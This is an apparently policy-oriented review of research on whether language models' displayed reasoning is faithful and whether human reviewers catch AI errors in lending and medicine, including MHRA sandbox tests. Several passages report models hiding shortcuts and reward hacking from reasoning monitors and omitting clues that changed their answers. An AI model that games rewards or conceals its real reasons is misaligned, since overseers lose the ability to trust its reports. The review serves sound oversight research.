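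A model's explanation can be logically valid and still omit a clue that changed its answer. In 2026 Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete*, tested six small models on arithmetic, science and general knowledge. They added the correct answer to the question, disguised as a guess by the user, and collected 30 cases per model in which a wrong answer became right. The explanation failed to credit the guess in 90% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model, or 173 of 180 overall. In 87 of those 173, the explanation was a valid derivation of the answer, so an examiner who checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong.

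One of the researchers did all the marking, and the models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Adding any sentence to a question can change the answer, so a control with an irrelevant remark would have strengthened the result. Richards and colleagues say their experiment shows that such explanations exist but not how common they are in ordinary use, which no current method can measure.

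Other researchers edit the reasoning instead of the question. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing steps and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary to the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". In OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of the six tasks. The paper attributes this difference to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers, but Grok-4's reasoning mode did worse than its ordinary mode at judging the sentiment of a text.

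Removing steps can make reasoning look less faithful than it is. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which a model worked out that the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" did not change the answer, because the model could reach 12 by other routes, including memory. The model may still have used the step the first time. The test can also make reasoning look more faithful than it is, since a text with a missing step may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

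### Results in medicine

o4-mini did badly on only one task, MedQA, a set of medical exam questions where just 24% of its steps were necessary. Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found an even lower figure in a clinical test. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that only around 10% of steps individually affected the result, and that removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. A likely explanation is that such questions rely heavily on recall, so a model that has already learned the answer can produce it with little help from the steps it writes first.

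*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and found that correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than wrong ones. A maker therefore cannot use a high exam score as evidence that the displayed reasoning is faithful. The paper gives the example of a student who has learned that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student will answer many questions correctly but misdiagnose the patient whose heart trace points to a different cause.

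*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on medical questions with added hints. Hints that pointed to a wrong answer reduced accuracy substantially, and two of the three models almost never acknowledged them. When doctors and lay participants rated the explanations, the doctors saw differences between the models, but the lay participants rated all three about equally good. Patients may therefore struggle to tell which models give better explanations.

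All of these studies used test questions. A real consultation is longer and messier, and a model may have to work through it in writing, so the reasoning could matter more to the answer. The low figures are a good reason for a regulator to ask for a test of the actual product, but they do not predict the result of that test.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can make reasoning less faithful without meaning to. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

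Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that shortcut-related language in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

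On a pessimistic reading, displayed reasoning is too easy to spoil to be worth much as evidence. A small mistake in training was enough to spoil it, and the resulting text looked cleaner. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work by OpenAI researchers in which deliberate pressure had a similar effect. When the OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of, the model learned to produce harmless-looking text while still cheating.

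The same figures also support a more hopeful reading. Before the penalty took effect, a reader could have found almost nine in ten shortcuts in the reasoning, and even afterwards could have found more than six in ten. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. So the reasoning might have remained a useful warning sign without the penalty, which is Google's argument for not penalising what a model writes there.

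The hopeful reading has somewhat better support, because the comparison run suggests that the penalty was the cause. But both runs were small, and Google did not use the penalised one in any product. To rely on displayed reasoning, a regulator would need to know whether the developer had trained it to look a certain way, and a medical device maker or bank that buys a model may not know.

Regulators could add to this pressure. The makers of OncoFlow looked for clarity and consistency in its explanations, and if approval depended on those qualities, developers would have a motive to train for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, advises against training reasoning to "look nice". It also does not recommend publishing models' internal reasoning, because companies might then tidy it up for the public. Giving regulators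 confidential access would avoid some of that pressure.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

In a paper first published in 2025 and revised in November 2026, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. It is unnecessary because researchers can also study a model in other ways, such as by measuring and altering its internal activity, and insufficient because it can persuade readers without reflecting what produced the answer.

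One definition of a faithful explanation sets four conditions: each step must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must actually depend on the steps, the explanation must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The explanation does not have to describe every internal operation.

Researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which gave the rough size of the answer. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer and the described method were both correct, but the description was incomplete because it left out the lookup.

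Barez and colleagues are also concerned about how other researchers use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers and judged that 21.7% relied on the displayed reasoning as a true account of the model. The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance. Thirteen papers are too few to show much about either law or finance.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that many hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what happened in the model, so omitting a hint does not prove that the rest is false. They ran hint tests on three small models and found that at least 80% of the answer switches failed the test. When they replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and as many as 60% changed for one model, so the reasoning had influenced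 some of the answers.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a clue's influence passed through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives option C a 10% probability when there is no clue. If the researcher leaves out the clue but pastes in the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, and the probability rises to 30%, the reasoning has carried 20 percentage points of influence, even if it never mentions the clue. If the researcher instead adds the clue but keeps the reasoning written without it, and the probability rises to 25%, the clue has 15 points of direct influence. They found that reasoning that did not mention a professor's opinion still carried part of the opinion's influence in all three small models.

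This shows that displayed reasoning can affect a model's decision, but it is less reassuring to a supervisor. For example, an applicant's name might lead a lender's model to write a harsh paragraph about the applicant's debts, which might then lead the model to refuse the loan. The paragraph would be a cause of the refusal but would not disclose the influence of the name.

Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times, and counted how often at least one of the explanations mentioned the clue. With 16 attempts, one model came close to 90% when the clue was a professor's opinion. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentioned the clue at random one time in ten would also mention it at least once in 16 attempts more than 80% of the time. They answer that random mentions would increase similarly with more attempts for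 every kind of clue, whereas mentions of clues hidden in data or formatting barely increased in the small models. However, random mentions would also barely increase if their rate were close to zero for those clues, so this doesn't settle the question. A borrower also gets only one letter, so the relevant rate is how often a single explanation mentions the clue.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what a model reports, and they do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the test can overstate unfaithfulness, and they want people to keep using chains of thought for monitoring. Whether an explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete often does not matter to a regulator. In the United States, a letter refusing credit breaks Regulation B if it leaves out the main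 reason.

A company can also use the word "faithfulness" in its file to mean something much weaker. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, score it partly by counting specialist terms and looking for phrases such as "based on" or "according to". They acknowledge that an answer can score well despite factual errors. A supervisor who sees only the score might assume that the company tested what caused its model's decisions.

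### Bad reasons and good reasons

Displayed reasoning can help to find problems even if it cannot rule them out. The Frontier Model Forum says in a brief that developers have already used it to detect cheating and deception. The Forum argues that it works best when the harmful act needs complex reasoning, because current models cannot do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A biased loan decision may not need a long chain, since the model could respond to a postcode as quickly as to an income.

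Suppose a lender's model has refused 1,000 people, and postcode improperly decided 100 of the cases. If the model's reasoning mentions postcode in those cases as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its clues, it will do so in 25 of them. Suppose it also wrongly cites postcode in 9 of the other 900. A supervisor reading the reasoning will then find 34 cases that cite postcode, and postcode will have decided 25 of them. A mention of postcode therefore raises the chance that it decided the case from 10% to 74%.

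In the remaining 966 refusals, the stated reason is an acceptable one, such as high debts. Postcode decided 75 of these, or about 8%, only slightly below the supervisor's starting figure of 10%. A bad stated reason is therefore a strong ground for investigation, but an acceptable one is only weak evidence that postcode didn't decide the refusal.

A respectable reason would be better evidence that postcode did not decide a refusal if the model's displayed reasoning mentioned such influences more often. If it mentioned them 90% of the time, postcode would have decided only 10 of the 901 refusals with respectable reasons, about 1%. But the lender cannot assume that a rate measured in a hint test applies to its own refusals. Researchers plant the clue in these tests and know where to look for it, and a model whose reasoning mentions a professor's opinion may still omit a postcode.

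The value of monitoring may also change from one model to the next. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. The test did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody could have considered the result then. According to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI was planning in September 2026 to use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. If models do more of their work outside the written reasoning, a record that shows no problems will be even weaker evidence of how they behave.

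### Changing one input

A supervisor who suspects that postcode affects a lender's decisions can learn more by having the lender change the postcode than by reading the model's explanation. For example, a language model might refuse an applicant and give high debts as the reason. The lender then runs the application 100 times unchanged and 100 times with only the postcode changed. If the model approves 20 of the unchanged applications and 65 of the altered ones, postcode made a large difference, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points.

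The result does not depend on the model's account of itself, because the lender changed only one thing and a difference that large must have come from that change. The lender can check the reason given in the letter the same way, by reducing the debts listed on the application.

An applicant far from the borderline may get the same decision with either postcode, even if the model treats one less favourably. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a more sensitive measure for mortgages. It compares applications with names typical of Black and White Americans in each band of credit scores, holding income, location and loan size constant. It records both the decision and how strongly the model favoured approval over refusal. A lender could use the second measure to find a bias that would change decisions only for borderline applicants.

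A weakness of these experiments is that somebody has to think of the right factor to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a partly automated search that tries many possible factors and keeps those that affect decisions but that the reasoning rarely mentions. One of its tasks uses 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The method counts the decisions that change in each direction when a factor changes. Suppose 90 applicants lose a loan and 50 gain one. If the factor were irrelevant, the 140 changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The method also requires stronger evidence as it tries more factors, because a long search would otherwise find some that appear to matter only by chance.

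A similar test in medicine, *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), changed only the patient's pronouns in about 23,000 case descriptions and compared the reasoning that GPT-4.1 produced for each version. The reasoning shifted in some cases. But the study measured how similar the texts were, and two almost identical texts can still end in different advice. A regulator would also want to know whether the recommended treatment changed.

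Changing one input can also fail to reveal a bias that depends on several. If the model infers where someone grew up from their school, surname and employer together, changing the postcode may have no effect, while changing all of these details might create an applicant unlike any real one. A model that detects a test may also behave differently during it, though an ordinary application with one altered field contains little that would indicate a test.

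Thorough checks of reasoning are slow and costly at high volume because they need experts and many extra runs, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. It is cheaper to change an input and have a computer compare the two decisions, because nobody has to read the explanations. This test also works on a model the lender has bought. A supervisor could choose the applications and the changes so that the lender could not prepare for them.

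## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is not a safeguard if its reader cannot use it to spot mistakes. A company's file may list human review as a safeguard, meaning that a doctor or loan officer reads the system's reasons and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers can test this safeguard by showing people outputs known to be wrong, varying the explanation, and counting the errors they catch.

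### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

The FCA research note *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, February 2025) reports such a test on 8,860 UK adults from an online panel. Each participant judged the same five credit card decisions. For each one, they imagined being the applicant, read a profile and a letter from the lender, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew that an algorithm had helped make the decision and could be wrong, and they earned money for each right answer.

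The algorithm was a simple decision tree that the researchers had built from FCA credit records to predict missed payments. It correctly accepted one applicant, correctly refused another, and wrongly refused the other three. One wrongful refusal was based on false data, a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. The other two resulted from flawed logic. The algorithm refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their credit limit, because it used only debt collection accounts to decide. It refused someone who earned £280,000 because it did not take income into account.

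The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of letter:

- The data letter, which served as the control, listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the average for past applicants. It did not show which items the algorithm had used.
- The factors letter listed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
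- The combined letter added sources and averages to the factors letter.
- The rule letter added to the combined letter the exact rule that had decided the case.

All four letters were truthful, and the rule letter was about as faithful as an explanation can be. The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly with the data letter, and the difference in percentage points with each of the other letters.

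| Decision | Data letter | Factors letter | Combined letter | Rule letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

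People caught the false data whichever letter they read, because they could compare the letter with the profile. They were much worse at catching flawed logic, and even worse when the letter showed more of it. Of those who read the rule letter, only 31% challenged the refusal of the applicant who earned £280,000.

Some people who challenged a wrong decision misidentified the error. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, of the people who rightly challenged the £280,000 refusal, 61% picked the correct reason with the data letter and 44% with the rule letter. Multiplied by the shares who challenged the refusal, these figures imply that about 31% of everyone with the data letter both caught the error and identified it, compared with about 14% with the rule letter. Identifying the error mattered because the letters warned that the lender would reconsider only if the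 applicant gave a valid reason.

Participants did not notice that the extra detail was hurting them. With the data letter, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and 62% thought they had enough information. The other letters raised confidence by 4 to 6 percentage points and satisfaction with the amount of information by 12 to 16 points. A firm that only asked customers which letter they preferred could choose the one that served them worst. Similarly, most clinicians surveyed about OncoFlow badly wanted to see the AI's reasoning, but this does not show that seeing it would help them.

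### Why more detail might hurt

Belton and colleagues suggest two hypotheses, though they did not design the experiment to test either. One is that people spot simple errors more easily when they have less to read. The data letter had six rows, while the other letters listed only the items the algorithm had used, sometimes in a single row. This could explain the slightly better results on false data.

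The other hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it, but forget to ask whether it makes sense. In the £280,000 case, the rule refused people who had a late payment, had paid off 2% or less of their credit and were using more than 78% of their limit. The applicant met every condition, so a reader who checked the rule against the table would have found nothing wrong.

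The best evidence for this second idea comes from comparing the combined letter with the rule letter, which differed only in the rule. Adding the rule cut the share of people who caught the £180,000 error from 71% to 59%, and the £280,000 error from 36% to 31%.

Comparisons with the data letter are harder to interpret. Only that letter warned that the algorithm did not always consider all the information shown, which is almost a hint about the £280,000 case. It also showed the applicant's income beside an average of about £43,000, which made the omission easier to notice.

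It is also debatable whether the £280,000 refusal was wrong. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments, but a cautious lender might refuse anyone who had paid late and was using 80% of their limit, whatever they earned. Nobody in the experiment had really lost a loan. Three of the five decisions were wrong, which would be an alarming rate for a real lender, and none was a wrongful acceptance. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

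The note represents its authors' views and sets no requirements for firms. But the Consumer Duty already requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes. This experiment gives them good reason to test what customers do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

### Clinicians and bad advice

An earlier trial found that a truthful explanation did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased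 model. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.

The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps recovered about two points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial cannot rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

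The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

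Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

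NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and half the cases in the first group had no planted error. The harm when a doctor read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably greater than the average. The trial measured automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It did not compare advice with and without reasons, so it did not measure the effect of an explanation.

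Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and very experienced ones rated 45.5% correctly.

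### Step-by-step reasons and citations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for displayed reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a plain answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw plain answers.

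Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors being better able to tell when the model was wrong, but their figures only partly support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw plain answers followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. Radiologists who saw the list of five followed its wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. Step-by-step reasons were therefore much safer than the list, but no better than a plain answer at helping radiologists reject an error.

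The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons gained more from following good advice, but they also received slightly better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. An analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the output still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, they could easily have missed a small benefit.

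The radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step reasons for it contained errors, and 90.8% of the time when the reasons were sound. Either they were not checking the reasons, or they were not acting on the errors they found.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from a model, and that adding a chain of thought did not restore it. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

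The American exemption for some medical software assumes that doctors can check citations, which might make citations seem safer than reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this idea on 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

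Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no passage supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven when it is not.

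The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the quality of the citations. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. Physicians also used the citations sensibly much of the time, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But checking citations fails for errors that look well sourced, which are the ones doctors most need help catching.

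A direct warning may work better than more reasons. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, as with language models used as graders, the traffic light would miss any error that the rating models shared.

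### Loan officers

Experiments on professional reviewers in finance seem rarer than those on clinicians. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang describe a field experiment with loan evaluators at a large Asian microloan company. The evaluators added nothing to the final result when they had machine explanations alone. When they had both explanations and extensive information about the applicant, they made better lending decisions and showed less gender bias.

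Differences from the FCA's experiment may explain why this result seems to conflict with the idea that less information makes errors easier to spot. The evaluators were professionals who could look for patterns the model had missed, while the FCA's participants were members of the public looking for a mistake in a letter. The evaluators' extra information was also about the applicant, so it gave them a way to disagree with the model, whereas the FCA's rule letter added detail about the model.

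Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that in another field experiment by Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. Both results suggest that human review can improve lending under the right conditions. But they concern the overall quality of lending decisions, so a supervisor cannot use them to estimate what share of a model's errors a bank's own reviewers would catch.

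### Testing the human check

A file that says "a human checks the explanation" describes a procedure. It gives a regulator no reason to assume that the procedure catches errors, and the experiments suggest that it often would not. The regulator could ask the firm to plant errors among correct outputs, have its usual reviewers work through them without knowing which are which, and report two figures:

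detection rate = planted errors caught ÷ all planted errors

false alarm rate = correct outputs overturned ÷ all correct outputs

The rate at which reviewers overturn correct decisions matters because most outputs of a good system are correct. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors will correct 180. If they also overturn 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions, they will introduce 194 new errors, leaving the firm with 314 errors, 14 more than it would have had without them.

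The firm should report detection separately for each kind of error. In the FCA's experiment, a lender that planted only false data could have reported a detection rate above 90%, even though most people given the rule letter missed that income had been ignored. The errors should also run in both directions, as in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), where the AI wrongly recommended granting two loans and refusing two others. For a medical product, the planted errors should include fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong diagnosis and citations that are on topic but do not support the answer.

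To test whether the explanation itself helps, the firm would randomly give some reviewers the output with its explanation and others the output alone. A further group would judge the cases without AI, to show whether the system leads reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise avoid. The test has to be fairly large. With 200 planted errors and a detection rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 70% would take about 360 planted errors in each group, and more if a few reviewers handled most of them, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

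Reviewers may also be more alert in a test than at work. In the trials with planted errors, between 30% and 60% of the outputs were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone who has just approved 200 correct ones. A bank could measure more realistically how often reviewers catch errors by adding invented applications to the ordinary queue and stopping them before any money moved. In a hospital, a planted error in live care could reach a patient, so the hospital could test reviewers on old cases instead and monitor for over-reliance in daily work after release.

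## Sandbox and pilot trials of medical AI

Regulators can test a medical AI system without letting it affect anyone's care, or they can let it treat patients under supervision. The MHRA takes the first, more cautious approach in its AI Airlock. In the United States, the FDA and the state of Utah have each let companies offer AI systems to patients without some of the permissions they would normally need.

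### How the AI Airlock works

About 40 developers applied for the Airlock's pilot, which ended in March 2025. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five, but one became insolvent and did not finish. For phase 2 (April 2025 to March 2026), the MHRA chose seven of 51 applicants. Around three-quarters of the applicants in each phase were small companies. A third phase has funding of £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026).

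Developers could join the pilot without showing that their products performed well. Each had to have an AI product intended to become a medical device, hold the right to market it in the UK, and commit to taking part throughout. The MHRA favoured products that were innovative, could benefit patients, were ready for testing and raised a difficult regulatory question. A product with an unsolved safety problem could therefore be a good candidate.

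The Airlock has three test settings. In a simulation, clinicians, regulators, developers and other experts discuss a product in a workshop. In a virtual test, the developer runs the system on stored or artificial data. In a real-world test, the system runs where clinicians would use it, but its outputs don't affect decisions about patients, as in the shadow deployments the FDA has proposed. The name "real-world" can mislead, because in phase 2 the MHRA used it to mean tests on retrospective or synthetic data, which it says are not clinical investigations. Four of the seven phase 2 products went through only simulation workshops.

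The companies ran the tests themselves. In phase 2, they did all the virtual and real-world testing and analysed the results, while the MHRA helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). In the pilot, the agency did not review the products' technical files, some of which did not exist yet. Nor did it see the test datasets, so it could not verify that they were appropriate clinical data under British law. The MHRA considers this reasonable because it wanted to find gaps in regulation and was not assessing whether the products complied. But this approach means that the error rates in the MHRA's Airlock reports are the companies' own figures.

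### SmartGuideline and unanswered questions

Besides OncoFlow and a monitoring system called FAMOS, the pilot tested SmartGuideline, a tool from the company AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions about British treatment guidelines. It finds relevant passages and has a language model answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If it finds nothing suitable, it should decline to answer.

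AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o on questions drawn from national guidelines and the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines. UK doctors put the questions to one system or the other without knowing which. Human reviewers then looked for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and omissions (questions the system failed to answer).

| System tested | Answers checked | Hallucinations | Omissions |
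|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, first comparison | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| SmartGuideline, later version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, second comparison | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided hallucinations partly by refusing to answer. (The MHRA's workshop report also gives 35 omissions for this version, but out of 333 questions, a rate of 10.5%.) AutoMedica then added information on medicines and revised the system, and the remaining difference in omissions could have been due to chance. Some refusals depended on the wording of the question. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

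SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, which is a good result but does not rule out a low error rate. The comparison with ChatGPT-4o is less impressive, because the company classed only seven of ChatGPT-4o's 23 hallucinations as factual errors. It classed 12 as correct information that did not match the underlying source, and found that eight cited the wrong guideline. Some answers fell into more than one category. A wrong citation matters to a doctor who wants to check the advice, but counting only factual errors would reduce ChatGPT-4o's rate from 5.3% to 1.6%. SmartGuideline also had an advantage because the questions came from the same material it searches, and ChatGPT-4o is now an old model.

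AutoMedica also gave each system a risk score by multiplying likelihood by severity. ChatGPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9, which counted as high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2, which counted as low. The low score depends on the company's view that an omission carries no clinical risk, because a doctor who receives no answer has nothing to act on. Some workshop participants argued that missing information could be as harmful as false information, especially if the clinician did not know it was missing. If omissions had a severity of 3, SmartGuideline would score 6.

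The company's view is reasonable when the system visibly declines to answer, since the doctor can look elsewhere. The view would be wrong if an answer recommended a drug but left out an important warning. AutoMedica counted only complete failures to answer as omissions, so the 1.1% rate would not include such cases.

### AutoImpression and its machine grader

Philips brought AutoImpression, an early product that uses a language model to write the "impression", the short summary at the end of a radiology report. To get varied reports for testing, the company started with real ones from a Boston hospital, published without patients' names in the MIMIC-IV research database. It then had a language model write 4,000 synthetic reports in the same format but with different findings.

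Two American radiologists compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals. One said the synthetic reports were indistinguishable from real ones. But the radiologists' scores did not agree on any measure, and on one they tended to give opposite marks. The company suggested that the sample was too small or that the radiologists needed more training in scoring. Either way, their ratings were a weak standard for checking a set of 4,000 reports.

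One language model wrote impressions for the reports, and another graded them from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the findings support each statement). Two radiologists reviewed the grades for 70 impressions, making 140 judgements on each quality. They agreed with the second model's grade 84% of the time on clarity, 78% on groundedness and 75% on accuracy, but only 65% on completeness.

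The disagreements showed patterns in the grader's scoring. It gave many impressions a 9. It marked down groundedness when an impression left something out, which the radiologists counted as a fault in completeness. It also gave higher scores to impressions that included recommendations, whether or not they were appropriate. Some recommended surgery, which the radiologists said radiologists don't usually suggest. A developer that used these grades to improve its product could end up with one that recommends surgery more often.

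The MHRA uses the word "circularity" for the risk that an AI grader will reinforce another model's errors. It also reports that the test data, MIMIC-IV, was part of the training data for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model used in the project, so the model's results could partly reflect memorization of the test data.

Philips ran out of time to assess whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically accurate, so the project provides little evidence about whether the product is safe. It is more useful as a warning about method. The grader rewarded unnecessary recommendations, which radiologists discovered by reading a sample of its work. Making graders independent, as the FDA suggests, would not have prevented this.

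### Which of TORTUS's safeguards worked

TORTUS, a product in phase 2, drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation. A clinician must review the draft before it enters the patient's record. The maker, TORTUS AI, has self-certified the product as a class I device because it is meant only to document care. The company wanted to know how often drafts contained unsupported material that could influence a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. It called this "drift" from the intended purpose.

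TORTUS has two safeguards. The Context Guardrail screens anything the clinician types into the extra information box and is meant to block instructions, such as a request for a treatment plan. The Shell compares the finished note with the transcript and the typed information, then removes or rewrites statements that neither supports.

To measure drift, the company split each note into short passages and picked out those with no support in the consultation. It then used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each unsupported passage could affect care. In one simulated case, the note included advice to the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the doctor had not given. A note counted as showing drift if it contained even one such passage.

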